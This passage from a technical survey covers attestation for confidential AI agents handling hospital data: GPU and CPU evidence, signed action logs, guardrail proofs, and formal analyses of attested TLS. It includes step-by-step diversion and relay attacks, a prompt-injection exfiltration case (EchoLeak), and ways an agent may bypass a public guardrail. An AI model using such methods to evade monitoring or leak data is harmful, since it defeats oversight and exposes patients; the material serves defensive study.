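| GPU firmware and mode | NVIDIA and the cloud operator | GPU report, with its hash in the platform report |
| Agent code and built-in prompt | Specialist firm | Hash on first use |
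| Base model and adapters | Model company and specialist firm | Hash on first use |
| Limits on tools and other agents | Specialist firm and hospital | Hash of the agent's policy on first use, and of the user's policy for each task |
| Task input and result | O and A | Hash for each task |
| Replies from tools and other agents | T, B and others | Log of calls, with no expected value to compare against |

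Bodea and colleagues timed each layer over 100 runs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Attesting every layer afresh would take almost 26 seconds per task. If the platform, model and agent attestations are cached, each further task adds only about 0.2 seconds, so ten tasks take roughly 28 seconds of attestation instead of more than four minutes. Their agent tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models take longer to hash.

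Omega caches a hash of the weights as it loaded them, so if something altered the weights in memory later, new reports would still contain the old hash. Omega relies on isolation between its components to prevent such changes. However, the prototype did not isolate components by privilege level, and the team tested it without the trusted boot. From a separate measurement, the team estimates that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's task time.

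Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a formal model of a protocol, proved two properties of Omega's protocol in about 200 seconds, assuming an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. The first is that after platform attestation, the user shares a key with a genuine Omega instance that the attacker doesn't know. The second is that after a valid differential report, that instance computed the result for that request with the required code, model and policy. Both proofs assume that the CPU's and GPU's attestation works and that Omega has a secure channel to the registry. They cover the protocol's design and would not reveal a bug in the prototype's code.

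### Joining the evidence of the processor and the GPU

The GPU that runs A's model produces its own evidence, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's hardware. As the GPU starts, it derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks the chain, fetches a signed report, and compares the firmware and driver details with the expected ones. If they match, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds that the report includes a nonce from the party requesting it. A valid report shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode. It doesn't identify the weights that a program later loads, and O can't tell from it which server the GPU is in.

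O can therefore reach the wrong conclusion if it checks the two reports separately. M could run a genuine confidential VM with an ordinary GPU attached, forward O's nonce to a confidential GPU in another machine, and send O both reports. Each would have a valid signature and the right nonce. Unless the software in the VM requires a verified GPU, the patient records would end up in memory that M can read. *TEE.fail* reports borrowing GPU evidence from another computer in much this way. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes the same weakness when a TEE and a trusted platform module attest independently for one machine. An attacker can concatenate reports from different sources, so the paper proposes a single composite report.

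Designers usually remedy this by putting one piece of evidence inside the other. Omega places a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) covers machines that strangers contribute to a network. Its design embeds the GPU's report and details of the machine in the corresponding field of the TDX evidence. The VM's disk stays encrypted if this attestation fails at startup, and each VM attests again roughly every 72 minutes. The CPU's evidence is a natural place to combine the two because, according to *C8s* (2026), a GPU can only use confidential mode with a processor that supports it.

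Nesting shows only that software inside the VM held a particular GPU report. If M controls the host, it might hand the VM a report from a distant GPU. The encrypted channel protects against this because its session keys come from an exchange with the same GPU that proved its identity, so the host cannot redirect the data to another device. Omega sets up the channel with SPDM, a protocol that lets the parts of a computer authenticate one another. All of this assumes that the report data came from the VM's software, but M can write any hash there with a stolen CPU attestation key.

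### What changes after the measurement

A's next step depends in large part on input that arrives after the measurement, such as the conversation so far, notes from earlier tasks and tool replies. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) lists ways to corrupt this input, including inventing past conversations, altering tool results and writing one agent's data into another's context.

Some of these attacks have technical defenses. Omega encrypts A's long-term memory and numbers each entry with a counter, so it can detect an operator who restores an old copy. *Protecting Context and Prompts* proposes cryptographically tying each piece of context to one user or agent, and letting a step run only when the context contains a signed record of an earlier step. For example, A could be blocked from using customer data until a record shows that another step anonymized it.

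These methods establish where the text came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. They don't help when harmful text arrives by the normal route, for example when T correctly returns a patient's file containing an instruction someone typed to forward other files. This is prompt injection, like the web page with hidden instructions. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Even Omega's differential report would be valid after such an attack, since A did compute that result from O's input.

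*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a hijacked authorized agent. It studies the problem on supercomputing clusters, where an agent inherits its user's logins and file permissions and can leak data through its ordinary encrypted connection to a model provider. The paper's system, AEGIS, attests to the agent's behavior while it runs. Software on each machine intercepts the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a verifier at regular intervals. The verifier compares this evidence with a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes permitted for the task, which is derived from the task itself. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the job, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

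With evidence every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the team implemented, with a median delay of under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows tested. The profiles alone caught only 75% of attacks. The rest required a list of known injection patterns, a kind of defense that the paper elsewhere criticizes as easy to evade. The design also assumes that the defender controls the cluster, including the software that collects the evidence. For A, the cloud operator would have that control, and A runs in a confidential VM to keep the operator out. The collector would therefore have to move inside the VM and into the measured code.

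*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a limit that perhaps no monitor can remove. If a legitimate situation and one arranged by an attacker look identical to an agent when it must act, any fixed policy has to treat them alike, so it either blocks some proper requests or allows some attacks. The argument applies only to claims the agent can't check, and the paper mentions cryptographic attestation of a sender's identity as one way to reduce these claims. If A can verify that a message came from O, an attacker gains nothing by writing "this is the hospital" in a patient file, but A still can't verify the file's medical contents.

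Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as Omega's defense against backdoors from model providers, but it detects only the swap of an approved model for a tampered copy. If the approved model was already poisoned, its weights still match the approved hash. For that case, Forough and colleagues recommend controls outside the TEE, such as reproducible builds and records of how the model was fine-tuned. They add that a TEE also faithfully executes a badly specified or misaligned agent, so the hospital has to judge A's goals by testing A or by trusting whoever did.

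### Attesting that a guardrail ran

O may care less about A's exact composition than about one safety measure inside it. Agent developers often advertise a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, but users can't see whether it runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for developers to prove that the guardrail runs while keeping the agent private.

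In one design, the TEE measures the guardrail but not the agent. An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The TEE measures the wrapper at startup, before the developer loads the private agent as a secret input. For each response, the wrapper requests evidence whose custom data field holds a hash of the user's input and the response. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, checks the signature and recomputes the hash.

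The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The simulated attacks changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the evidence or the response itself, and verification caught all of them. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing the evidence took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The required server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in memory.

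The proof is only as useful as the guardrail. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter Llama Guard 3 found 54% of unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can keep adjusting the agent's bad advice until it passes. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part of the agent to prompts that can't execute. They warn against advertising the result as a proof of safety.

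The setup would also need changes before the hospital could rely on it. It relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly, and it doesn't hide inputs and responses from the agent's developer, who should not see patient records. The experiment called Llama Guard through an outside API, so the measurement covered the code that sent text to the filter but not the filter's weights.

### Signed records of actions

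An auditor who wants to know what an agent did needs a record, which the agent's own software normally writes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from an "action evidence package", a signed log entry that states what the agent did, who authorized it and what came of it. The signature shows that the agent's software held a certain key, but the entry could look the same if the operator had quietly swapped the model.

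Sokolov ties each log entry to RATS evidence. He hashes the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, and a trusted platform module signs the hash along with its registers, one of which contains a measurement of the model. A reviewer then gets two verdicts. The first, based on the log and the policy, is authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate. The second, based on the hardware evidence, is attested, contested if the measurements don't match, or expired if the evidence is stale. The scheme is designed to expose actions that are authorized but contested, which the log alone would not reveal.

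Sokolov tried four cases. A correct state with a fresh nonce came out as attested, a changed model measurement as contested, and a replayed statement as expired. The check rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. This small demonstration used a software emulator in place of the security chip, an invented log entry, and a stand-in value instead of the hash of a real model. It shows that the binding works as a protocol. Sokolov also notes that a reviewer generally can't rerun the model to confirm an output, because models sample their words at random and parallel arithmetic on GPUs can give slightly different results.

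TRACE is an attempt to standardize such records. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains:

- the model's provider, version and a hash of its weights
- the hardware platform and the measurement
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it
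- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the tool calls and their number
- where the software was built, and a verifier's judgment of the evidence

The record also links to a public append-only registry. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), developers downloaded the package nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, though such counts include automated downloads. Version 0.1 is a draft, and later versions may be incompatible with it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE removed all mentions of the Coalition for Secure AI, which the foundation had named as host of the technical work.

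The example record names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. An agent that reaches a closed model through an API does not hold the weights, so it cannot hash them, and that entry would depend on the provider's word or on evidence from the provider's machines. The example has no separate field for the system prompt, the adapters or the agent's memory. It contains only a hash of the tool calls, so a reviewer needs to get the calls themselves from somebody else to learn what A did. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft, defines a signed format for that fuller account, including messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Records in this format can also form part of RATS evidence. In A's case the account would include patient records, so whoever stores it for auditors would have to protect it as carefully as A's memory.

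## Attaching evidence to a TLS connection, and diversion to another machine

Even if A's evidence is complete, O must not send patient records until it knows that the VM described in the evidence is the machine at the other end of its TLS connection.

Most designs link the evidence to the TLS connection through the key that signs the handshake. The VM generates that key pair itself and puts a hash of the public key in the report data. Designs differ in when the platform signs the evidence, which determines how recent the evidence is and how much of TLS must change.

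### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) classifies attested TLS by whether attestation happens before, during or after the handshake. In pre-handshake attestation, A's platform signs the evidence before O connects, usually when the VM starts. A puts the evidence in its certificate and shows the same certificate to every client. Existing TLS libraries can handle this because they let A supply any certificate and let O add its own checks. However, O cannot send a nonce before the evidence is signed.

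In intra-handshake attestation, O sends a nonce in its ClientHello, and A's platform signs the evidence between the key exchange and A's authentication. The TLS libraries at both ends must support new extensions, and some designs also add messages or change how TLS derives its keys. Sardar points out that the evidence is fresh only as of the handshake and covers only facts available then.

In post-handshake attestation, O and A complete an ordinary handshake with A's web certificate, and O then asks for evidence over the encrypted connection. The main proposal uses exported authenticators, a 2022 standard that lets one end of an open connection prove that it holds a certificate's key. Usama and Tiru (2026), who presented the proposal to the IETF, say its benefits include leaving the TLS messages and key derivation unchanged and letting O ask for new evidence later on the same connection.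 The drawback is that the connection works before O has checked A's software, so an application might start using the session before attestation has succeeded. According to IETF's *SEAT*, the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, Paul Wouters doubted that a formal analysis would cover this period.

### RA-TLS, Intel's design of 2018

Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, described a pre-handshake design called RA-TLS, for servers running in SGX enclaves. It works as follows:

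1. When the enclave starts, its code generates a new key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and doesn't save it to disk.
2. The code requests evidence with a hash of the public key in the report data.
3. The code builds a certificate for the public key, places the evidence in custom extension fields, and signs the certificate with its own private key.
4. When a client connects, the enclave sends this certificate in the usual message and signs the handshake with the same key.
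5. The client's TLS library calls a checking function supplied by the developer. This function verifies the evidence and confirms that the hash in the report data matches the key in the certificate. The application then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

Knauth and colleagues built RA-TLS for OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS without modifying any of them, since all three already let developers add certificate checks. A typical web certificate was about 1,100 bytes, while an RA-TLS certificate was about 6,200 with Intel's older attestation service and at least 11,000 with the newer method, which includes certificate chains and revocation lists. Compression could halve the size of RA-TLS certificates, and clients could store the parts that seldom change.

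The evidence is as old as the key. A client can reject expired evidence, but Knauth and colleagues note that a client running in an enclave may have no clock it can trust. This also applies to O, which runs in protected hardware.

The design also loses the link between the server's key and its domain name, as Knauth and colleagues acknowledged, because an RA-TLS server signs its own certificate and relies on SGX to establish its identity. They suggested that an authority could sign the extended certificate through ACME, the protocol that automates certificate issuance, but left this as an extension to the design.

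### The withdrawn intra-handshake design

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues, 2026; draft-fossati-tls-attestation) adds a nonce to this scheme. O sends the nonce in its ClientHello, along with a list of the evidence formats it can check. A picks a format, or ends the connection if it supports none of them. A then requests evidence that covers the nonce and the public half of its TLS signing key, which the draft calls the TLS Identity Key.

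The platform signs a statement about the VM and a small key service running inside it, and that service signs a statement about the TLS key. A sends both statements as evidence in the Certificate message and signs the handshake transcript with the TLS key. O forwards the evidence to its verifier. If the result is acceptable, O uses the public key from the evidence to check A's signature.

The design also lets A demand evidence from O, and both could do so in one handshake. In the passport model, the exchange needs no nonce. A privacy weakness is that a server acting as attester sends its evidence before it knows who the client is, so M could connect to A to learn what A runs and how well patched it is.

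The draft has two modes. In the attestation-only mode, the evidence replaces the certificate, and the TEE generates the TLS key itself. In the combined mode, A sends a normal web certificate with the evidence attached, and the certificate's key must be the attested key. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend the combined mode for regular applications because attestation alone is vulnerable to identity spoofing, particularly when someone finds a previously unknown flaw in a class of hardware. They reserve the attestation-only mode for special cases such as setting up a machine for the first time. Yet in their worked example for confidential computing in the cloud, the case closest to O and A, the Certificate message contains only evidence.

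Version 10, dated July 23, 2026, opens with the sentence "This draft has been withdrawn" and gives no reason, though it still contains the full design. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, attribute the withdrawal to the vulnerabilities they had discovered. Three weeks earlier, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on the withdrawn draft, had posted a new version of a successor with the same title, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. The successor starts from authentication with long-term credentials and adds evidence about the software.

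The successor has met a different objection. The charter of the IETF group that now handles the subject rules out changes to TLS messages and key derivation. *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, a message to the group's mailing list, objects that the successor adds a message and extends the key derivation. The old design is still in use. According to its critics Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing both follow it.

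### The formal analysis

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) tested an interoperable version of RA-TLS and the intra-handshake draft with ProVerif. Like Tamarin, ProVerif searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) models the client as also being the verifier, and the server as a confidential VM with its own TLS key. Many such VMs may share one physical machine, which has a single attestation key. The attacker controls the network, may learn TLS keys, long-term keys and attestation keys, and may break weak key exchanges or hash functions. The model assumes that the client has the right reference values and root keys and that the platform collects its facts correctly. Because the model merges the client with the verifier, it leaves out the traffic between them, so Sardar expects real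 deployments to face more attacks than the model can show.

The researchers turned each security goal into a logical statement about events in the protocol. For server authentication, whenever a client completes a handshake with certain parameters, a server must recently have completed one with the same parameters. To express the binding of evidence to a connection, they require that a client and a server that hold the same evidence *e* also hold the same secret *s*:

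∀ *e*, *s*, *s′*: Client(*e*, *s*) ∧ Server(*e*, *s′*) → *s* = *s′*

| Goal | RA-TLS | Intra-handshake draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attacker does not know the attestation key, the server's TLS key or the client's encryption key | Holds | Holds |
| The client has reached the intended server | Fails | Fails |
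| The evidence belongs to this connection's secrets | Fails | Fails |
| Both ends agree on all TLS and attestation parameters | Fails | Fails |

The nonce fixed only freshness. The binding failures still allow relay attacks, in which M presents a genuine machine's evidence as its own. The server authentication failure still allows diversion, in which O's connection ends at a different machine whose evidence O also accepts.

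The server authentication goal excludes cases where the server's keys have leaked or the cryptography is weak. Both protocols still failed it. In February 2025, Sardar told the IETF's TLS group that the draft breaks server authentication even if every attestation mechanism works perfectly.

For RA-TLS, this confirms what Knauth and colleagues had admitted about the domain name. The finding about the draft mattered more, because the draft was being proposed to the IETF as a standard, with confidential computing as a priority. That finding applies only when evidence is used alone. In their conference poster, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura claim that no attested TLS protocol verifies the server's identity. This is too broad, because in the draft's combined mode the client also checks an ordinary certificate.

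### A diversion, message by message

Suppose O connects to A using the draft's attestation-only mode. M controls a router between them. M has also rented a genuine confidential VM and started it from A's published image, creating a copy called A′.

1. O sends a ClientHello meant for A, with its key share *g^x* and a nonce. M forwards the message, unchanged, to A′.
2. A′ replies with a ServerHello that holds its own key share, *g^y*. O and A′ now share the secret *g^xy*.
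3. The platform under A′ signs evidence that covers O's nonce and the TLS key of A′. A′ sends the evidence in its Certificate message.
4. A′ signs the transcript with that TLS key and sends its Finished message.
5. O's verifier finds a valid signature from genuine hardware, the right nonce and A's measurement. O takes the public key from the evidence and confirms the signature on the transcript.
6. O sends its own Finished message, followed by the patient records, to A′.

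M did not change any bytes, so TLS's transcript checks detected nothing. All of the evidence was also true. The measurement doesn't cover A's hostname, and A′ never had to prove that it had a right to use that hostname.

The harm to the hospital depends on what A's image leaves unspecified. A′ runs the specialist firm's code in sealed memory, so M can't read the records directly. But M chooses whatever the software loads after launch, which may include the addresses of B and T, the system prompt or the model's weights. M could also place A′ in a country where the hospital may not lawfully send patient data, or attack the memory bus of a machine it owns.

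If M has stolen an attestation key, it doesn't need A′, because it can answer the ClientHello itself and forge the evidence at step 3. Sardar also warned the TLS group about this case, and pointed out that a cloud provider that had broken into its own hardware would have no incentive to report it.

Researchers disagree about which of these cases should be called diversion. The poster describes diversion to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. The definition in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) requires the attacker to have some machine's attestation key. Sakurai, who proposed certificates that tie a machine to its owner, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. That view leaves out the settings M controls and where the data ends up, which both matter to the hospital even if the hardware is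 sound.

TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM showed how to steal an attestation key or produce false evidence. That is the hardest part of the stronger attack, so its premise is realistic. Sardar's guidelines also report that attackers have exploited diversion in practice in these three projects since the warning of February 2025. This somewhat overstates the evidence, and BadRAM became public two months before the warning.

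### Keeping the certificate and adding evidence

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura argue that these protocols replaced authentication with attestation when they should have used both. They propose that O require a web certificate for A's hostname as well as the evidence. The IETF working group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, also describes a need to bind a peer's attested state to conventional authentication.

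With that rule in place, M's plan fails at step 4. A′ can send A's certificate, which is public, but it can't sign the transcript because it doesn't have the certificate's private key. O ends the connection before sending any records. A stolen attestation key doesn't help M either, since it can't produce a signature from A's web key.

TLS makes this awkward. The CertificateVerify message holds one signature and proves possession of one key, but the server now has two, one certified by an authority and one vouched for by the hardware. Sardar's team modeled five ways around this:

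- changing the CertificateVerify message so that it can hold two signatures
- sending two CertificateVerify messages
- defining a new signature algorithm
- adding a separate Attestation message
- changing CertificateVerify and also deriving a new value from the connection's secrets to put in the evidence

In the version with two messages, for example, A signs the transcript first with its web key and then with the key from its evidence. All five versions restored server authentication in ProVerif. Only the last version tied the evidence to any of the connection's secrets, but not to the keys that encrypt application data, so relay attacks need a separate defense.

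The draft's combined mode avoids the problem by using one key for both purposes, and post-handshake attestation avoids it by finishing an ordinary handshake before any evidence arrives. Both need a certified private key, and the combined mode also needs that key to be inside A's VM. Sardar left open how the key gets there.

A key server could send the key to any VM whose evidence shows the right measurement. But if the server checks only the hardware and the measurement, it will also give A's web key to A′, M's rented copy, or to M directly if M can forge evidence. M can then divert O's connection and present a valid certificate. Sardar's slides describe this problem in Trustee, a key server for confidential containers.

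Sardar argues that with both checks an attacker has to break one specific machine instead of any machine in the world. This holds in the formal model because each physical machine has its own certificate and keeps the private key in a security chip. An agent's operator may well load one certificate and its key into every copy of the agent, or keep the key on a load balancer. M could then steal the private key from the weakest of those places and combine it with an attestation key from elsewhere.

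### What identity means for an agent with many copies

To decide which VM should receive A's key, the specialist firm has to define what makes a VM "A". The firm may run fifty identical copies behind one address, start more in the morning and shut them down at night.

One way to identify an agent is by its software, meaning its code, configuration and policies, and to leave the "who" to humans. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, reported that nearly every discussion of agents at its 2026 summit arrived at this idea. It suits a fleet of interchangeable copies, but diversion exploits it because the software on A′ matches too. Adding configuration to the measurement would narrow the attack, since M could no longer point A′ at M's own tools. However, O still couldn't tell whose copy it had reached.

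Another answer is the instance, meaning one particular running VM. O needs that particular VM when A holds something the other copies lack, such as a half-finished task or notes from an earlier conversation. The TLS key generated inside the VM can identify the instance. However, RA-TLS makes a new key at every start, so O can't recognize a restarted agent by its key. The withdrawn draft recommends keeping the key inside the TEE so that a client can recognize the same peer in later sessions.

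Instance identity is hard to set up. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS Protocols for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) shows a mismatch in the model, where evidence describes one VM but the certificate describes a physical machine that may host many. Evidence formats have fields for the platform instance and the owner, but these are typically null, according to Sardar's earlier slides. Filling them in wouldn't stop a hostile cloud operator, which could give O the identifier of a machine it had already compromised. A list of approved instances would also go out of date whenever the firm started another copy.

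The remaining answer is the operator, the party responsible for the agent. A has two operators, the specialist firm that runs the software and the cloud that owns the machine. A web certificate for A's hostname identifies the firm, at least as the holder of the domain, and every copy can share it. Sakurai's endorsements identify the owner of the machine. The hospital's contract is with the firm, so it most needs to check the hostname, together with the measurement. Checking both keeps out M's rented copy as long as the firm controls who gets the certificate's key. These checks don't distinguish between the fifty copies, so if O has to return to a task in progress, it also needs to remember the key of the copy working on that task.

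## Relay attacks on attested connections

If O checks A's web certificate as well as its evidence, M's rented copy of A can no longer take A's place. But the certificate doesn't tie the evidence to the keys that encrypt the connection, and a relay attack exploits this gap. The rented copy was a genuine confidential VM, but in a relay, O's connection ends at M's own computer, which may have no protection, and M shows O evidence that A's hardware signed. A relay harms the hospital more because M can read the patient records directly.

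Press coverage has blurred the difference between relay attacks and diversion to a compromised machine. SC Media's July 2026 article *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a diversion but cites tests of relay attacks as evidence.

### What the researchers modeled

The main study, *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar and colleagues, ESORICS 2026), examines intra-handshake attestation, in which the attester's platform signs the evidence during the TLS handshake. In the motivating case, an orchestrator or another agent calls an agent. The caller is the TLS client and checks the evidence, while the called agent is the TLS server and supplies it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) traces the work to an instruction from an IETF area director, who supervises working groups,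 to explore this kind of attestation exhaustively.

The team used ProVerif and built on an existing formal model of TLS 1.3. It started from a version of the protocol that already fixed diversion, so any remaining attack would be a separate problem. The content of the report data is a single parameter in the model, and changing it produces a new protocol to test. According to Sardar and colleagues, several IETF participants have reproduced the results, and some wrote their own formal models or built a working demonstration of the flaw.

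The model covers only evidence from the server. An agent that connects to its orchestrator to collect work would be the TLS client, so the study's results don't cover its evidence. The model also leaves out resumed connections, because the team knew of no attested TLS design that used them.

The researchers did not attack a running multi-agent system. They have published their formal analysis but not their exploit code. Agents motivated the work, but the formal model does not include a language model, Agent2Agent messages or MCP calls, so the results apply to any client that sends secrets to an attested server.

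### Seven candidate binders

The team looked for values that a designer might put in the report data to connect the evidence with the handshake. It found four:

- **The client's TLS nonce** is the random number that every ClientHello contains.
- **The client's attestation nonce** is a separate random number that O generates for the evidence.
- **The early exporter** is a value that TLS software can compute as soon as it has the ClientHello. In a handshake without an earlier session it depends on nothing else, so anyone who sees the ClientHello can compute it too.
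- **The server's public key** is the key that A uses to sign the handshake. The private half should stay in A's VM.

Of the other three binders, one combines the attestation nonce with the early exporter, one combines the nonce with the public key, and one combines all three values. The early exporter is not the exporter secret that TLS derives at the end of the handshake.

### Three goals, from weak to strong

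A binder works if O and A cannot hold the same evidence while having different connection secrets. The earlier analysis of RA-TLS and the withdrawn draft set the same condition. In the new study, the researchers test it for three different secrets, which gives three goals:

- **G1** uses the shared secret *g^xy* from the key exchange.
- **G2** uses the client's handshake traffic secret, which TLS derives from *g^xy* and a hash of the ClientHello and ServerHello.
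- **G3** uses the client's application traffic secret, which TLS derives from *g^xy* and a hash of everything up to the server's Finished message.

Each goal implies the one before it. If O and A have the same application traffic secret, they must have started from the same *g^xy* and seen the same messages, unless two different inputs gave the same hash. Those messages include the ClientHello and ServerHello, so O and A also have the same handshake traffic secret. By the same reasoning, they can have the same handshake traffic secret only if they have the same *g^xy*. A binder that fails G1 therefore fails all three.

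*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) identifies G3 as the goal that matters to the hospital. The client's handshake traffic secret protects only O's Finished message, which contains nothing confidential. The application traffic secret protects the patient records.

### A relay, message by message

Suppose A hashes O's attestation nonce together with its own TLS public key and puts the hash in the report data, as several products have done. M controls the network and has obtained A's TLS private key. O relies on the evidence and doesn't separately require a web certificate for A's hostname.

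1. O sends a ClientHello meant for A, with its key share *g^x* and a nonce. M holds the message back.
2. M opens its own connection to A. Its ClientHello contains O's nonce but M's key share, *g^m*.
3. A replies with its key share, *g^y*. A's platform signs evidence that covers the nonce and A's TLS public key, and A sends the evidence in its Certificate message. M and A share the secret *g^my*, so M can decrypt the message.
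4. M answers O's ClientHello with another key share, *g^z*. O and M now share the secret *g^xz*.
5. M sends O the certificate and evidence that it received from A.
6. M signs the transcript of its connection with O, using A's TLS private key, and sends a valid Finished message.
7. O's verifier finds genuine hardware, A's measurement and the right nonce. The public key in the certificate matches the report data, and the signature on the transcript is valid.
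8. O sends the task and the patient records, encrypted with keys that M also has.

O and A hold the same evidence, but O's shared secret is *g^xz* and A's is *g^my*, so G1 fails. M can stay hidden by passing the task to A over M's own connection and returning A's answer. M can also change the task or the answer. A can't tell that its caller is M unless A authenticates its clients.

M can read the records because it did the key exchange with O itself, so the attack doesn't let it read connections that it only recorded. *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's account of the flaw in their own product, describes the attacker decrypting traffic with the stolen key, but in TLS 1.3 that key only signs. M also can't just forward O's ClientHello at step 2, as their diagram suggests, because A would encrypt its reply under a secret that M doesn't know.

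### What changes with the other binders

With either nonce alone, M doesn't need a key from A. It forwards the nonce to A, collects the evidence and attaches it to a certificate for its own key pair. O can't detect the substitution because the evidence contains nothing about the server's key. M only has to control the network and be able to connect to A.

If the evidence is bound only to the public key, M needs A's private key but doesn't need a connection to A during the attack. The evidence has no nonce, so M can collect it once and reuse it for as long as O accepts its age.

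The early exporter makes step 2 harder. To get evidence with the right exporter value, M has to send A the original ClientHello, including O's key share. A then encrypts its certificate and evidence under keys derived from *g^xy*, which M can't compute. O and A must therefore share the same secret, so G1 holds. But the exporter does not depend on the ServerHello, and ProVerif still found that G2 fails.

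| Report data | Where designers used it | Does M need A's TLS private key? | G1: shared secret | G2: handshake traffic secret | G3: application traffic secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce | None listed | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | None listed | No, but M must be able to read A's encrypted reply | Holds | Fails | Fails |
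| Server's public key | None listed | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | No, but M must be able to read A's encrypted reply | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, Meta's revised design | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the withdrawn IETF draft | Yes, and M must be able to read A's encrypted reply | Holds | Fails | Fails |

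These results come from the September 6, 2026 version of the researchers' IETF draft. In their first summary, in February, Miladinovic and colleagues reported that all the binders failed even G1, but the three with the early exporter now pass it.

How much the remaining failures matter for those three depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. The researchers assume an attacker who can break weak hash functions and weak key exchanges. If the key exchange is sound, M would presumably be unable to read A's reply and extract the evidence. Sardar and colleagues stress that none of the published advisories depends on weak cryptography. But the products in the first advisories use the nonce and public key without the exporter, so those advisories don't show whether the exporter binders can fail without weak cryptography. Sakurai lists refusing weak algorithms as one of the conditions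 for safety, and notes that O can check this through attestation because the TLS settings are part of the measured software.

### Why evidence in the handshake reaches only the second goal

The researchers' repair combines a new binder with a change to the CertificateVerify message, and it achieves G1 and G2 but not G3. They conclude that intra-handshake attestation may not be able to achieve G3 without additional assumptions.

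Evidence sent during the TLS handshake can't include the application traffic secret, or a hash of it, in its report data. TLS computes that secret using a hash of the handshake messages up to the server's Finished message, and those messages include the evidence. A would have to know the secret before requesting the evidence, but the secret can't be computed until A has the evidence. Evidence produced after the handshake doesn't have this problem.

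Sardar and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as tying evidence to an unauthenticated peer. When A's platform signs the evidence, O has exchanged key shares with someone on the network but has not yet checked any signature from that party. A designer can still tie the evidence to the key exchange. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), for example, proposes hashing the server's key share into the evidence.

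### CVE-2026-33697 and the advisories that followed

The researchers notified a vendor on October 7, 2025, which acknowledged the report in December. They informed the IETF in January 2026. Ultraviolet, the company behind Cocos AI, discussed the flaw publicly on February 27 and issued an advisory on March 23 with a severity of 7.8. CVE-2026-33697 followed on March 26 with a severity of 7.5. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw its own entry the same day.

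CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both SEV-SNP and TDX. OpenCVE, another vulnerability database, reproduces a March 27 triage entry that lists no known exploitation and classifies the attack as not automatable, but rates its technical impact as total.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Flaw in the advisory | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
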